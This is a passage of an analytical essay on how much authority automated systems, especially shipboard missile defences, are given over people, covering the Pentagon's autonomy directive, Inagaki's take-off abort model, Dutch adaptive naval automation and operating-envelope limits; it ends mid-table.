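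- An operator supervises it, which means that he or she can monitor an engagement and halt it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.
- It selects and engages materiel, such as missiles or drones, and not people.
- It provides local defence, either of an installation with personnel or of a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

The two kinds of attack closely match the two measures of time. A time-critical attack leaves a short time budget, and a saturation attack brings more events than the crew can handle one at a time, as in the salvo of five slow missiles.

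The exemption covers only the senior review. The department must still test the weapon realistically, including against an adversary who adapts, and must record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

The directive therefore does not tell designers to automate when time is short. It makes approval easier for one kind of automation, and urgency is not always necessary even for that. A neighbouring clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets, without any mention of time-critical attacks. The department seems to regard supervised defence against objects as comparatively low-risk, whether or not there is a hurry. (The Deputy Secretary of Defense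 can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but there the hurry is to get a weapon into service.)

The supervision requirement is also hardest to meet where the exemption is most useful. Against the missile travelling at 1,000 m/s, an operator may be able to stop later shots but not the first, so the first shot depends on limits people set beforehand.

The directive's 2023 conditions may have changed or may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. It is unclear from public reports up to early December whether the department issued the update. By law, the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days. Outsiders know little about how the existing version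 works in practice because the department has said little about which weapons went through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

One dispute about the update is over what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that selects targets and assigns drones or missiles to them, because that software increasingly makes the lethal decision. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update. The wider definition could matter a great deal for air defence, because a network that assigns interceptors from several ships might need its own approval or exemption, even if every launcher on those ships already has one.

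The Pentagon wants to field more autonomous systems quickly. It plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### From defence to attack

The time argument is now spreading from defensive systems to targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg News reviewed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, according to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

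The argument for more automation is weaker for attacking forces, because they can often choose how fast to work, while a ship under attack cannot. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran in early 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but the planners could have assigned more people to check targets or struck fewer of them. Some attacks do have real deadlines, for example when a mobile missile launcher is about to drive away. Even then, waiting usually means losing an opportunity, while a ship that waits to defend itself may be sunk.

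### Fast and wrong

One objection to automating more as time runs short is that a fast decision can still be wrong. If a machine fires at an airliner in half a second, its speed has no benefit, and it may repeat the mistake before anyone understands what went wrong.

Supporters of the time rule can accept this. The expected-value comparison already counts the machine's errors, and it favours the machine only if they cost less than the errors of a hurried or absent person. With nobody able to respond in time, the condition for letting the machine act is

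*p* × (1 − miss rate) × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × false-fire rate × cost of a false fire.

The left side is the harm the machine prevents and the right side is the harm it causes. Reaction speed affects the formula only through the miss rate, which would be 1 for a machine too slow to respond.

The civilian examples easily meet this condition because their false alarms do little harm. A needless reactor trip loses some electricity, a needless pull-up spoils a manoeuvre, and a needless autoland puts an aircraft down at the wrong airport. The emergencies these systems prevent are often fatal, so the systems could be wrong quite often and still be worth having. Air defences can tolerate fewer false alarms, because a missile fired at an airliner by mistake could kill as many people as a missile that hits a ship.

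Reactor designers also use redundancy to reduce errors. A typical protection system has four separate channels and trips the reactor when any two signal a fault. If each channel independently gives a false signal one time in a hundred, two or more will do so together about six times in 10,000. If each independently misses a real fault one time in a hundred, the system will miss it about four times in a million, because at least three channels must fail together. An air-defence system gains less from this approach because four radars may agree on an aircraft's position and speed without showing whose it is.

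The target's speed sometimes helps with that, however. No crewed aircraft flies at 1,000 m/s a few metres above the sea, so the missile that leaves the crew no time may also be easier to recognise. An object at 300 m/s could be a missile or a friendly jet, but the crew has 58 seconds to find out. In this example, the machine acts alone only when the target is easiest to identify. A designer can build this into the operating envelope by limiting automatic fire to objects that fly too fast and too low to be anything but missiles. This is not a complete safeguard, since the track may be wrong. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles (a later section returns to these accidents).

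So the reply to the objection depends on people choosing the envelope before the emergency, testing the machine inside it, and checking that it still behaves as it did in the tests. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey that gives some reason to doubt that this always happens. It covered officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six reported risks in using their project in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, out of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But uncertainty about monitoring weakens an argument that relies on a system's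 tested performance.

Newer AI is harder to test. Auto GCAS and reactor trips follow fixed rules, so engineers can test the same version that will operate. Homeland Security News Wire points out that a weapon which keeps learning in combat may no longer match the version that passed its tests, and that an enemy can feed it misleading data. Directive 3000.09 calls for further testing after such changes, but a unit in battle is unlikely to be able to do it. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence but said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* recounts.

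A fixed operating envelope has another drawback. If it is wide enough for a missile attack, it may also let the weapon fire by itself through weeks of ordinary traffic, when nearly every contact is harmless and the crew has plenty of time to judge each one. The time rule implies that once the attack is over, the weapon should again need permission to fire. Inagaki's model of aborted take-offs, described in the next section, applies this reasoning to a decision for which the time available shrinks as the aircraft gathers speed.

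## The case for changing the level during operations

Some engineers conclude that no fixed level of automation suits both quiet hours and sudden attacks. They want people to do most of the work when little is happening, so that they stay busy and keep up their skills, and the machine to take over some of that work when events come too fast.

Airline pilots already change the level of automation during a flight. They usually steer and control the climb themselves at take-off, give one of the two jobs to the automation during the climb, give it both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Inagaki points out that a designer who had to fix the allocation for the whole flight could automate neither job, either one, or both, and that none of these four choices would be practical.

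Not every change in automation level during operations is adaptive. If strong winds force an airliner onto a runway without equipment for automatic landing, the pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. Inagaki calls this change dynamic but not adaptive, because nobody applied a criterion of safety, performance or workload. In adaptive automation, a trigger (an event, measurement or prediction) causes the change. Designers disagree about what the trigger should be and who should act on it.

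### From Illinois to the Pilot's Associate

The idea grew out of a project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which the US Air Force sponsored at the University of Illinois in 1974. William Rouse later recalled that the researchers first worried about getting the technology to work, not about how pilots would interact with it. They then found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Lists of what people and machines do best helped little because in many situations either could do the task acceptably. Rouse saw no reason to give such a task permanently to one of them.

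When pilots heard about the idea in 1974 and 1975, their responses ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", in Rouse's words. By 1987, he found them positive but still conservative (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*).

The Pilot's Associate, a joint programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force, extended this idea. Its cooperating expert systems assessed the aircraft and its surroundings, responded to immediate threats, worked out how those threats affected the mission plan, and gave the pilot information when he or she needed it. The designers generally required the pilot's consent before the system acted, and envisaged exceptions only where failing to act would have immediate, dire consequences. The programme exposed many gaps in the technology, and Rouse concluded that nobody could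 design such an aid without thoroughly understanding everything else that happens in the cockpit.

### What can trigger a change

The simplest trigger is a critical event specified in advance, such as a missile crossing a set range. When it occurs, the automation can carry out a complete action without the pilot (level 7 or above), or prepare an action and leave the final step to the pilot (level 5). It can also take over minor display tasks so the pilot can concentrate on the important ones.

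Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, works on this principle. According to the 1992 report, the ship's commander sets a few rules, known as doctrine, for the current situation. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares a missile when, for example, an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but the operator still presses the fire button. In the fully automated mode, which the report describes as "Armageddon", the ship's defences operate by themselves.

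The commander can think these rules through before combat and tie them to current tactics. The designers kept the rule set small so that planners could understand its consequences, although even a few rules may interact in unforeseen ways. The main weakness is that the trigger fires at the same range whether the operator is coping easily or has fallen far behind.

**Measured performance.** A system can instead monitor the operator for signs of struggling, such as slower responses. Many laboratory studies add an artificial second task and treat poor results on it as a sign of overload. That is hardly feasible on a working warship, so a naval system would have to measure performance on the real job. It would also detect the problem only after performance had dropped.

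Physiological signals such as pupil size, heart rate and brain activity provide continuous readings even when a supervisor does little that is visible. But the body responds with a delay, and the readings can mislead because an operator who is working very hard may still be performing well. The readings also have to show which kind of load is too high, since a pilot overwhelmed by displays may still be able to take in spoken information. Some people also don't want to wear sensors throughout a shift.

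**Models of the operator.** The system can use a model to estimate the operator's load instead of measuring it. One type of model treats the operator as a server with a queue of jobs, in which flying the aircraft can interrupt monitoring. Another predicts that two tasks will interfere if they draw on the same mental resource, such as when both require listening to speech. A third compares the operator's actions with known scripts, searches for a plan that would explain any that do not fit, and flags the rest as possible errors. Designers can prepare these models in advance, but they are only as good as the theories behind them.

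Any single measure can mislead, so hybrid systems check whether several agree. A fast heartbeat, slow responses and a crowded radar picture together are better evidence of overload than any one of them alone.

Most of these triggers respond to workload, which differs from both situational risk and tempo. A single fast missile is extremely dangerous but may barely raise an operator's workload before it hits. Thirty harmless merchant ships may keep the same operator fully occupied. A designer who wants automation to follow risk will therefore need to include critical events among the triggers.

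### Who may change the level

Engineers call automation adaptable, rather than adaptive, when the operator changes its level, perhaps with a switch or a spoken command. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a form of adaptable automation based on "plays" from team sports, which players rehearse and then start by calling a name. A warship's crew might agree on a play for a close raid that hands neutral traffic to the machine, directs the sensors towards the threat, and switches missile defence to management by exception. One command would then replace a dozen separate adjustments, and the crew would know from practice what to expect.

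Supporters of human-centred automation, including Charles Billings and David Woods, hold that people must keep the final authority, including over any change of level. Rouse objected that people are least able to manage an aid when they need it most, because someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor it could probably do the job without it. De Greef and Arciszewski raise the same problem in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, where they argue that overloaded naval operators would probably neglect the extra task of switching levels. A supervisor could switch levels for them, but would need an independent measure of their workload.

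If the computer decides when to change the level, operators may have to keep watching it in case it makes a wrong change, which adds to the work it was supposed to reduce. Some of the experiments that Inagaki reviews favour changes made by people, while others favour changes made by the machine, especially when the workload rises abruptly.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability to compare two kinds of help for a driver who has not reacted when the car ahead brakes hard. The car can sound a warning or brake by itself. If the system's errors in reading the road and in reading the driver are independent, the chances of preventing a crash are:

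by warning = P(system sees the danger) × P(system sees the driver's inaction) × P(driver responds)

by braking = P(system sees the danger) × P(system sees the driver's inaction)

With invented probabilities of 0.70 for the driver's response and 0.95 and 0.98 for the other two steps, a warning prevents about 65 per cent of crashes and automatic braking about 93 per cent. Braking prevents more only because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. Both are equally likely to be triggered by mistake on a safe road, but needless braking does more harm because the car behind may hit the braking car. The system could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information, but a driver warned later has less time to respond.

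Changing the level is itself a function that designers can automate to different degrees, so the person and the machine can share it. A machine can suggest the change, make it once the crew approves, make it unless someone objects, or make it and then inform the crew. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a similar compromise for a driver who starts to change lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. "Soft protection" stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver override it by pushing harder, whereas "hard protection" ignores the driver's input for a while.

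### When to abort a take-off

Inagaki's best-known argument for letting a machine take authority concerns an engine alarm during take-off. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches the decision speed, V1, the standard rule is to abort the take-off. After V1, the rule is to take off and make an emergency landing, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. The crew calculates V1 beforehand from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway's length.

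The rule is simple, but pilots may have only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, understand it, decide, and begin to close the throttles. If the aircraft gains four knots a second, a pilot who takes two seconds must hear the alarm at least eight knots below V1. Inagaki's model makes these assumptions:

- The sensor can give a false alarm.
- The pilot can misread the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, and may hesitate when unsure whether the engine has failed.
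- The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation.

The model compares the expected loss, once the alarm has sounded, of giving authority to the pilot and to the computer. A simplified version for alarms before V1 shows how this works. Suppose the machine aborts at every alarm. Let *a* be the probability that the alarm is correct and *W* the harm of a needless abort. Then

machine's expected loss = (1 − *a*) × *W*

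The pilot may recognise a false alarm but may also dismiss a real one or react too late. Let *f* be the chance that the pilot believes a false alarm, *m* the chance that the pilot dismisses a real one, and *G* the harm of taking off with a failed engine when the aircraft could have stopped. Let *h* be the chance that the pilot starts to abort too late, and *R* the added harm of running off the runway. Then

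pilot's expected loss = (1 − *a*) × *f* × *W* + *a* × *m* × *G* + *h* × *R*

The machine should decide when its loss is smaller, which means when

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*) × *W* < *a* × *m* × *G* + *h* × *R*.

The left side is the harm the pilot avoids by recognising false alarms, and the right side is the harm the pilot causes by dismissing real alarms or stopping too late.

The table uses the invented values *a* = 0.9, *f* = 0.4, *m* = 0.02, *G* = 2 and *R* = 100. It also assumes that a needless abort does ten times as much harm at high speed.

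| | Far below V1 (*W* = 1, *h* = 0) | Close to V1 (*W* = 10, *h* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's expected loss | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Pilot's expected loss | 0.076 | 5.4 |

Far below V1 the pilot does slightly better, because hesitation does no harm and the pilot can ignore some false alarms. Close to V1, a 5 per cent chance of a late abort outweighs everything else. With these values, the machine is the better choice close to V1 once the chance of a late abort exceeds about one in 180.

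Inagaki's own analysis leads to similar conclusions. The pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate, unsure whether the engine has failed. In between, who should have authority depends on the situation. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that Sheridan and Parasuraman considered only the accuracy of decisions in their expected-value comparison, whereas Inagaki also considered whether decisions come in time.

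Designers could also make the decision easier for the pilot. A pilot who sees an "engine failure" message has to work out that it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a display that stated "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than a conventional one. But with the better display alone, decisions were less accurate than they could be when authority passed between pilot and computer.

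Take-off suits this kind of model because the computer always has the aircraft's speed and V1. An air-defence system can similarly estimate how long a missile will take to arrive, but it cannot judge as reliably whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile or how likely this particular crew is to hesitate.

### The Dutch naval design

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, designed adaptive automation for a warship's command centre. Their design assigns each task for each object separately to the operator or the machine. The objects are mostly tracks, the system's records of individual ships, aircraft and missiles. The tasks for each track are to establish its type, identify it as friendly, neutral or hostile, assess how much of a threat it poses and, if necessary, engage it. The machine can therefore identify twelve airliners while the operator identifies seven unknown aircraft.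 A system that divided work only by task would have to hand over all identification or none.

The machine forms its own view of every track all the time, even when the operator is responsible for it, and stores it separately from the operator's view. De Greef and Arciszewski describe four levels, which correspond only roughly to the ten-level scale:

| Level | What the machine does | What the operator does | Ten-level scale |
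|---|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its view on request | Does the task | About 4 |
| CONSENT | Also points out where its view differs from the operator's | Does the task and decides whether to accept the machine's view | 4 to 5 |
| VETO | Does the task and announces what it is doing | Can intervene | 6 to 7 |
| SYSTEM | Does the task alone | Is free for other work | 8 or above |

In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009), the crew limits these changes in advance through "working agreements". These set the lowest and highest permitted levels, so that the machine cannot take over responsibilities the crew wants to keep.

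Within those limits, the system can trigger two kinds of aiding. Local aiding is a backup for a single track that the operator has missed, perhaps through distraction. It starts when the track crosses a critical boundary, for example when a missile comes within a certain distance and nobody has engaged it. Global aiding relieves an operator who has too much to do. It takes over the tasks that matter least to the operator's awareness of the situation and returns them when the workload falls.

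The system estimates workload by counting the disagreements between the two views and timing the operator's responses to them. It also uses the total number of tracks and the number that are unknown, suspect or hostile, since those take more thought.

An earlier study, *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2007), shows why response times are not enough by themselves. It examined data from eight Dutch warfare officers who had tested a new workstation. One officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to acknowledge a signal, with a standard error of 3 seconds, so any response slower than 35.9 seconds would have triggered help. In one scenario, seven of his or her 21 responses were that slow, twelve were faster than the normal band, and two fell inside it. The band was probably too narrow, because a standard error measures the uncertainty of the average,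 not the spread of single responses.

The signals were also unevenly spaced, with one gap of more than seven minutes. A crew could become overloaded or inattentive in that time without producing a single slow response. Even 36 seconds is a long time to wait for evidence of trouble when the crew has 58 seconds to decide how to respond to a missile. The researchers therefore proposed that the system extrapolate the paths of approaching tracks to predict the workload a few minutes ahead.

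Two later experiments are more encouraging. In the first, 18 students handled scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 respectively showed hostile behavior. The students rated their workload significantly higher with each step, which suggests that the system can estimate workload from the radar picture. However, the scenarios differed greatly, and the number of tracks rose together with their difficulty, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

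The second experiment tested four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy in 20-minute scenarios. They performed clearly better with adaptive automation than without it, but their reported workload and trust did not differ. The sample was small, and because every scenario was meant to be busy, the results are weak evidence about crews that have spent hours with almost nothing to do.

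### One watch, from quiet to raid and back

Before a hypothetical watch, the crew sets working agreements that limit how high the automation level may go for each task. When identifying tracks, the machine may go up to SYSTEM for friendly and neutral ones, but only up to CONSENT for unknown ones. When engaging targets, it may go up to VETO for missiles, but only up to CONSENT for aircraft.

At two in the morning there are nine tracks, mostly airliners and merchant ships. Everything stays at ADVICE, and the crew identifies each track itself. The machine makes its own identifications in the background but shows them only when someone asks.

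An hour later, a large group of aircraft and boats approaches. The machine predicts that the crew will have 34 tracks within five minutes, 18 of them friendly or neutral. Global aiding moves the identification of those 18 tracks to SYSTEM, and the crew concentrates on the other 16.

A missile appears 25 km away, travelling at 300 m/s, while the crew is arguing about an unidentified aircraft. The interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, so the ship must fire before the missile is within 4.5 km. The designers have set the local trigger at 6 km to leave five seconds for a veto. When the missile crosses that line, the machine moves this engagement to VETO and announces that it will fire. Nobody objects, and it fires five seconds later. The unidentified aircraft stays at CONSENT no matter how long the crew ignores it.

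The example also shows a weakness of distance-based triggers. A missile at 1,000 m/s would cover the last 6 km in six seconds, far too little time for the interceptor. De Greef and Arciszewski note that time can usually be translated into range. But the right range depends on the target's speed, so setting the trigger in seconds would be safer. If the fast missile also appeared at 25 km, the ship would have 10 seconds before it had to fire. If establishing a track took all 10, there would be no time for a veto, and the crew would have to decide before the watch whether its agreement for missiles should extend to SYSTEM for such targets.

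When the raid ends, the number of tracks falls and the machine returns the friendly and neutral ones to the crew. If it took them over and returned them at the same threshold of 30 tracks, the work would go back and forth whenever the count hovered around 30, which engineers call short cycling. The designers could avoid this by leaving a gap between the thresholds, for example by having the machine take over at 30 tracks and return the work at 20. The crew also has to catch up on what the machine did in the meantime, and can use the stored differences between the two views as a list of what to check.

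### How far the idea has reached practice

Arciszewski et al. found no examples of adaptive automation in operational settings in the literature up to 2009, but this is true only if the term is limited to automation that responds to the operator's state. Aegis already changed its behaviour in response to critical events, and Inagaki counts automatic ground-collision avoidance in combat aircraft as a case of the computer taking control.

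The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since reviewed research on adaptive automation and its use in the commercial nuclear industry. The review defines adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor task performance or high workload. It describes this approach as a promising way to reduce complacency and the loss of awareness and manual skill. The review is a research information letter, so NRC offices may consider it when weighing new measures, but it is not regulatory guidance and does not require or approve any design.

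Air traffic control is another candidate because traffic varies and much of it can be predicted from flight plans. In CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a European research project, the assistant would decide how much help to give using forecasts of the controller's tasks and estimates of the controller's mental state based partly on physiological signals. This resembles the Dutch plan to predict workload from approaching tracks, but a controller usually has more warning of a busy period than a warship has of a raid. Success in air traffic control would therefore not show that the same triggers are fast enough for air defence.

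### The charge of unpredictability

Critics object that a machine which changes its own automation level gives operators one more thing to misunderstand. Inagaki describes how an operator can believe one condition holds while the machine detects another that differs only slightly, and then does something the operator didn't expect. More sophisticated triggers are harder to foresee. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, acknowledge that people may be unwilling to accept such automation even if it makes a system safer.

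Advocates can reply that conventional automation also surprises people. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and descended at 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed. No adaptive trigger was involved, and the pilots could have noticed the error from their displays. Inagaki proposes showing operators what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. For instance, a car with adaptive cruise control should show which vehicle it is following, so that the driver does not wait for it to brake for another car that has just cut in.

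The advocates' other answer is to settle most of the automation's behaviour beforehand. Aegis has a small set of rules that the commander chooses, the Dutch crew sets upper and lower limits, and a team that uses plays rehearses them. This works best for simple triggers. An officer can remember that the machine will act on any missile that nobody has engaged by 6 km, but can hardly predict when response times, heart rate and the number of tracks will together cross a threshold. The triggers that follow the crew's condition most closely are therefore the hardest for the crew to anticipate. Working agreements can prevent these triggers from automating weapons and limit them to routine work such as identifying airliners, although a wrong identification may still mislead the person who decides whether to fire.

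## The case against specifying levels at all

A system that changes its level of automation during operations still needs a list of levels to choose from, such as the four in the Dutch naval design. Some critics object to the list itself. They agree that designers have to divide work between people and machines, but doubt that one scale can describe the division or that a system's place on the scale predicts how well a crew will perform with it.

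### What a single number leaves out

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, rejected levels in a 2012 report on autonomy. The board conceded that levels were attractive but called them "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development, in a passage Shneiderman quotes. It wanted designers to state which mental tasks people and computers would each perform, allow that division to differ between phases of a mission, and make the trade-offs visible.

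Some practitioners gave up levels after trying them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines whose policies had ranked cockpit automation in a strict order. After some experience, several of these airlines concluded that no such order existed. A pilot can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on or off separately. Four aids allow 16 combinations. To rank the combinations, an airline would have to decide whether an autopilot without automatic throttle is more or less automation than automatic throttle without an autopilot, and the answer would not help a pilot choose between the two. The revised policies let pilots use the combination that suits the situation.

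Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. A speaker whose technical group had spent several meetings on two well-known scales asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is better evidence than this single anecdote, because they had used levels in service.

Giving each function its own level, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did in 2000, answers part of this objection. But Jamieson and Skraaning argue that if every function or device has a separate scale, and the levels also change during operation, the designer gets a detailed description of one system but loses the general predictions that made levels attractive.

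Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and two colleagues made a deeper objection in 2013, when they listed the usefulness of levels among seven "deadly myths" about autonomous systems. A scale of levels suggests that a designer can move work from a person to a machine and leave the rest unchanged. In practice, people and machines depend on each other within a task. If a machine takes over identifying radar tracks, the officer who decides whether to fire no longer learns about each track by identifying it. The officer now has to judge whether the machine's labels are right, which is a different job and may be no smaller than the old one.

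Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions because a single scale makes every gain in one look like a loss of the other. Surgical robots, for example, are highly automated, yet they let surgeons make more precise incisions. But he puts defensive weapons, along with airbags and pacemakers, among the systems with high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. He says these systems need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. His position is therefore close to the time rule in the situation that troubles air-defence designers most.

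The critics also disagree with one another. Johnson and his colleagues describe people and machines as partners in a joint activity, whereas Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or partners and should simply support what people do.

### One engagement, part by part

In 2014, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues published interdependence analysis, a design method based on their objection. The designer divides a task into parts and rates each person or machine twice on every part. The first rating is for whether they can do the part reliably, unreliably, only with help, or not at all. The second is for whether their help to someone else doing it would be essential, would make the work faster or more reliable, or is impossible. The designer then works out what each side must be able to see, predict and direct to make the useful kinds of help possible.

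The missile from the earlier example shows how this works. It appears 25 km away, travels at 300 m/s and leaves 58 seconds for a decision. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Part of the task | Crew alone | Machine alone | Help worth supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track the contact | Not in time | Yes, with occasional false tracks | An operator rejects a track that sea clutter caused |
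| Identify it | Only with the machine's measurements | Yes, but unreliably | Each supplies evidence that the other lacks |
| Decide whether to fire | Yes, if the contact's identity is clear in time | Yes, by applying a rule | The machine shows the time left, and an officer can order it to hold |
| Guide the interceptor | No | Yes | An officer can order the interceptor to destroy itself |
| Judge the result | Only with the machine's measurements | Yes, but unreliably | An operator checks the radar against a camera |

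Identification is the hardest row, because an object at that speed could also be a friendly jet. The designer would have to provide for three things:

- **Seeing.** The officer needs the evidence behind the machine's label, such as the contact's speed, its height and the lack of a transponder reply. The machine needs a way to receive what the officer knows, for example that a friendly jet with a broken transponder is due back.
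- **Predicting.** The officer has to know what the machine will do next and when, for instance that it will relabel the contact as hostile if it descends below 100 metres. The machine needs an estimate of whether the officer will respond in time.
- **Directing.** The officer needs a command that marks this one contact as friendly and stays in force if the machine disagrees. The machine needs an alert that draws the officer to this contact and away from less urgent ones.

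Suppose the machine wrongly labels 5 in every 100 friendly aircraft as hostile. An officer who sees only the label might catch one of the five errors, while an officer who also sees the evidence and knows about the returning jet might catch three. The first ship would then treat four in every 100 friendly aircraft as hostile, and the second ship would treat two that way. Both could be operating at level 6, with the same time for a veto. These invented figures show how two systems at the same level can differ in safety. In the earlier inequality for when a human check is worthwhile, *r* was the share of the machine's errors that a person catches. Here the design of the display changes *r* without changing the level.

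Pilots have a similar need. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that the main job of human-factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour. His argument covers cases where the automation works as designed and an accident or near-accident still follows.

If the 58 seconds pass and the officer has not responded, the machine must either hold fire or shoot. The analysis can show that the officer needs to know which it will do, but it cannot determine the right choice. The designer is therefore again choosing between levels 5 and 6.

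The ratings also apply to only one situation, so a designer would need several tables for one ship. In the earlier salvo of five such missiles, for example, the entry for deciding would change from "yes" to "not in time" for the last missile.

There is some practical evidence for the method. Johnson's team used it to design the controls for a humanoid robot in a DARPA competition and came first in the simulated round in 2013 and second in the 2015 final. But the teams differed in many other ways, so the results cannot show how much the method contributed.

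### Limits instead of levels

Another proposal is to specify an automated function's operating envelope and focus less on its level of automation. Carmakers already do this. Under the standard from SAE International, the engineering body that defines six levels of driving automation, designers also state an "operational design domain": the roads, speeds, weather and times of day they built a system for. Mercedes-Benz's first level 3 system, which German regulators approved in 2021, could drive by itself only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h.

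A vehicle's operating domain is often more informative than its level. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a city in traffic may both be at level 4. But the level is still useful because it determines who must act when the domain's conditions no longer hold. At level 3 the driver must take over on request, while at level 4 the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

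Jamieson and Skraaning point out that SAE's levels exclude automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in how the car moves. A car that brakes hard by itself to avoid a crash can therefore still count as having no driving automation.

For weapons, the most developed version of this approach is a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It groups possible limits into three kinds. Some apply to the weapon, such as which targets it may attack, where, and for how long. Others apply to the surroundings, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians or keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. The third kind requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon and step in. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that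 target people or whose effects are too hard to predict, and put limits of these kinds on the rest.

A captain might allow a ship's missile defences to fire by themselves under the following envelope:

- **Targets:** objects faster than 600 m/s and lower than 50 metres.
- **Area:** within 25 km of the ship.
- **Duration:** 30 minutes, after which the captain must renew permission.
- **Conditions:** no friendly aircraft in the area, and a radar that has passed its self-test.

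Suppose the ship meets 200 harmless contacts a day, and the machine would wrongly fire on one in 10,000 of them. If it may fire at any time, it will on average fire wrongly 0.6 times in a 30-day month. If the captain turns automatic fire on for only 30 minutes a day, and contacts arrive evenly, that falls to 0.0125. If tracking errors make 1 per cent of harmless contacts look fast and low enough to qualify as targets, it falls to about 0.0001. The machine fires without permission in all three cases, so the level is the same, but the risk has fallen by a factor of 4,800. (The true reduction is probably smaller, because contacts with faulty tracks are the ones the machine is most likely to misjudge.)

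The envelope does not cover the missile at 300 m/s, which is too slow to qualify. The crew needs a separate arrangement for it, which again raises the question of who acts if nobody responds. SIPRI and the ICRC seem to recognise this, since their third kind of limit is about the human role. An operating envelope and a level are both needed, because the envelope determines when a machine may act alone and the level describes what people do while it acts.

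A limit is also only as reliable as the means of checking it. A ship's instruments can measure speed, height and elapsed time, but not whether a boat has civilians aboard. A condition of that kind depends on someone finding out beforehand and on nothing changing afterwards.

### Do levels predict how people will perform?

Even if a level leaves much out, it would still be useful to designers if it predicted how people perform. Some psychologists think it does. They describe a "lumberjack effect" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls), in which more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails.

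The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a function, or if it automated a later function, such as deciding instead of analysing. The researchers ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation and by results on a given measure, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the measure rose whenever automation did, −1 means it fell whenever automation rose, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

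| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
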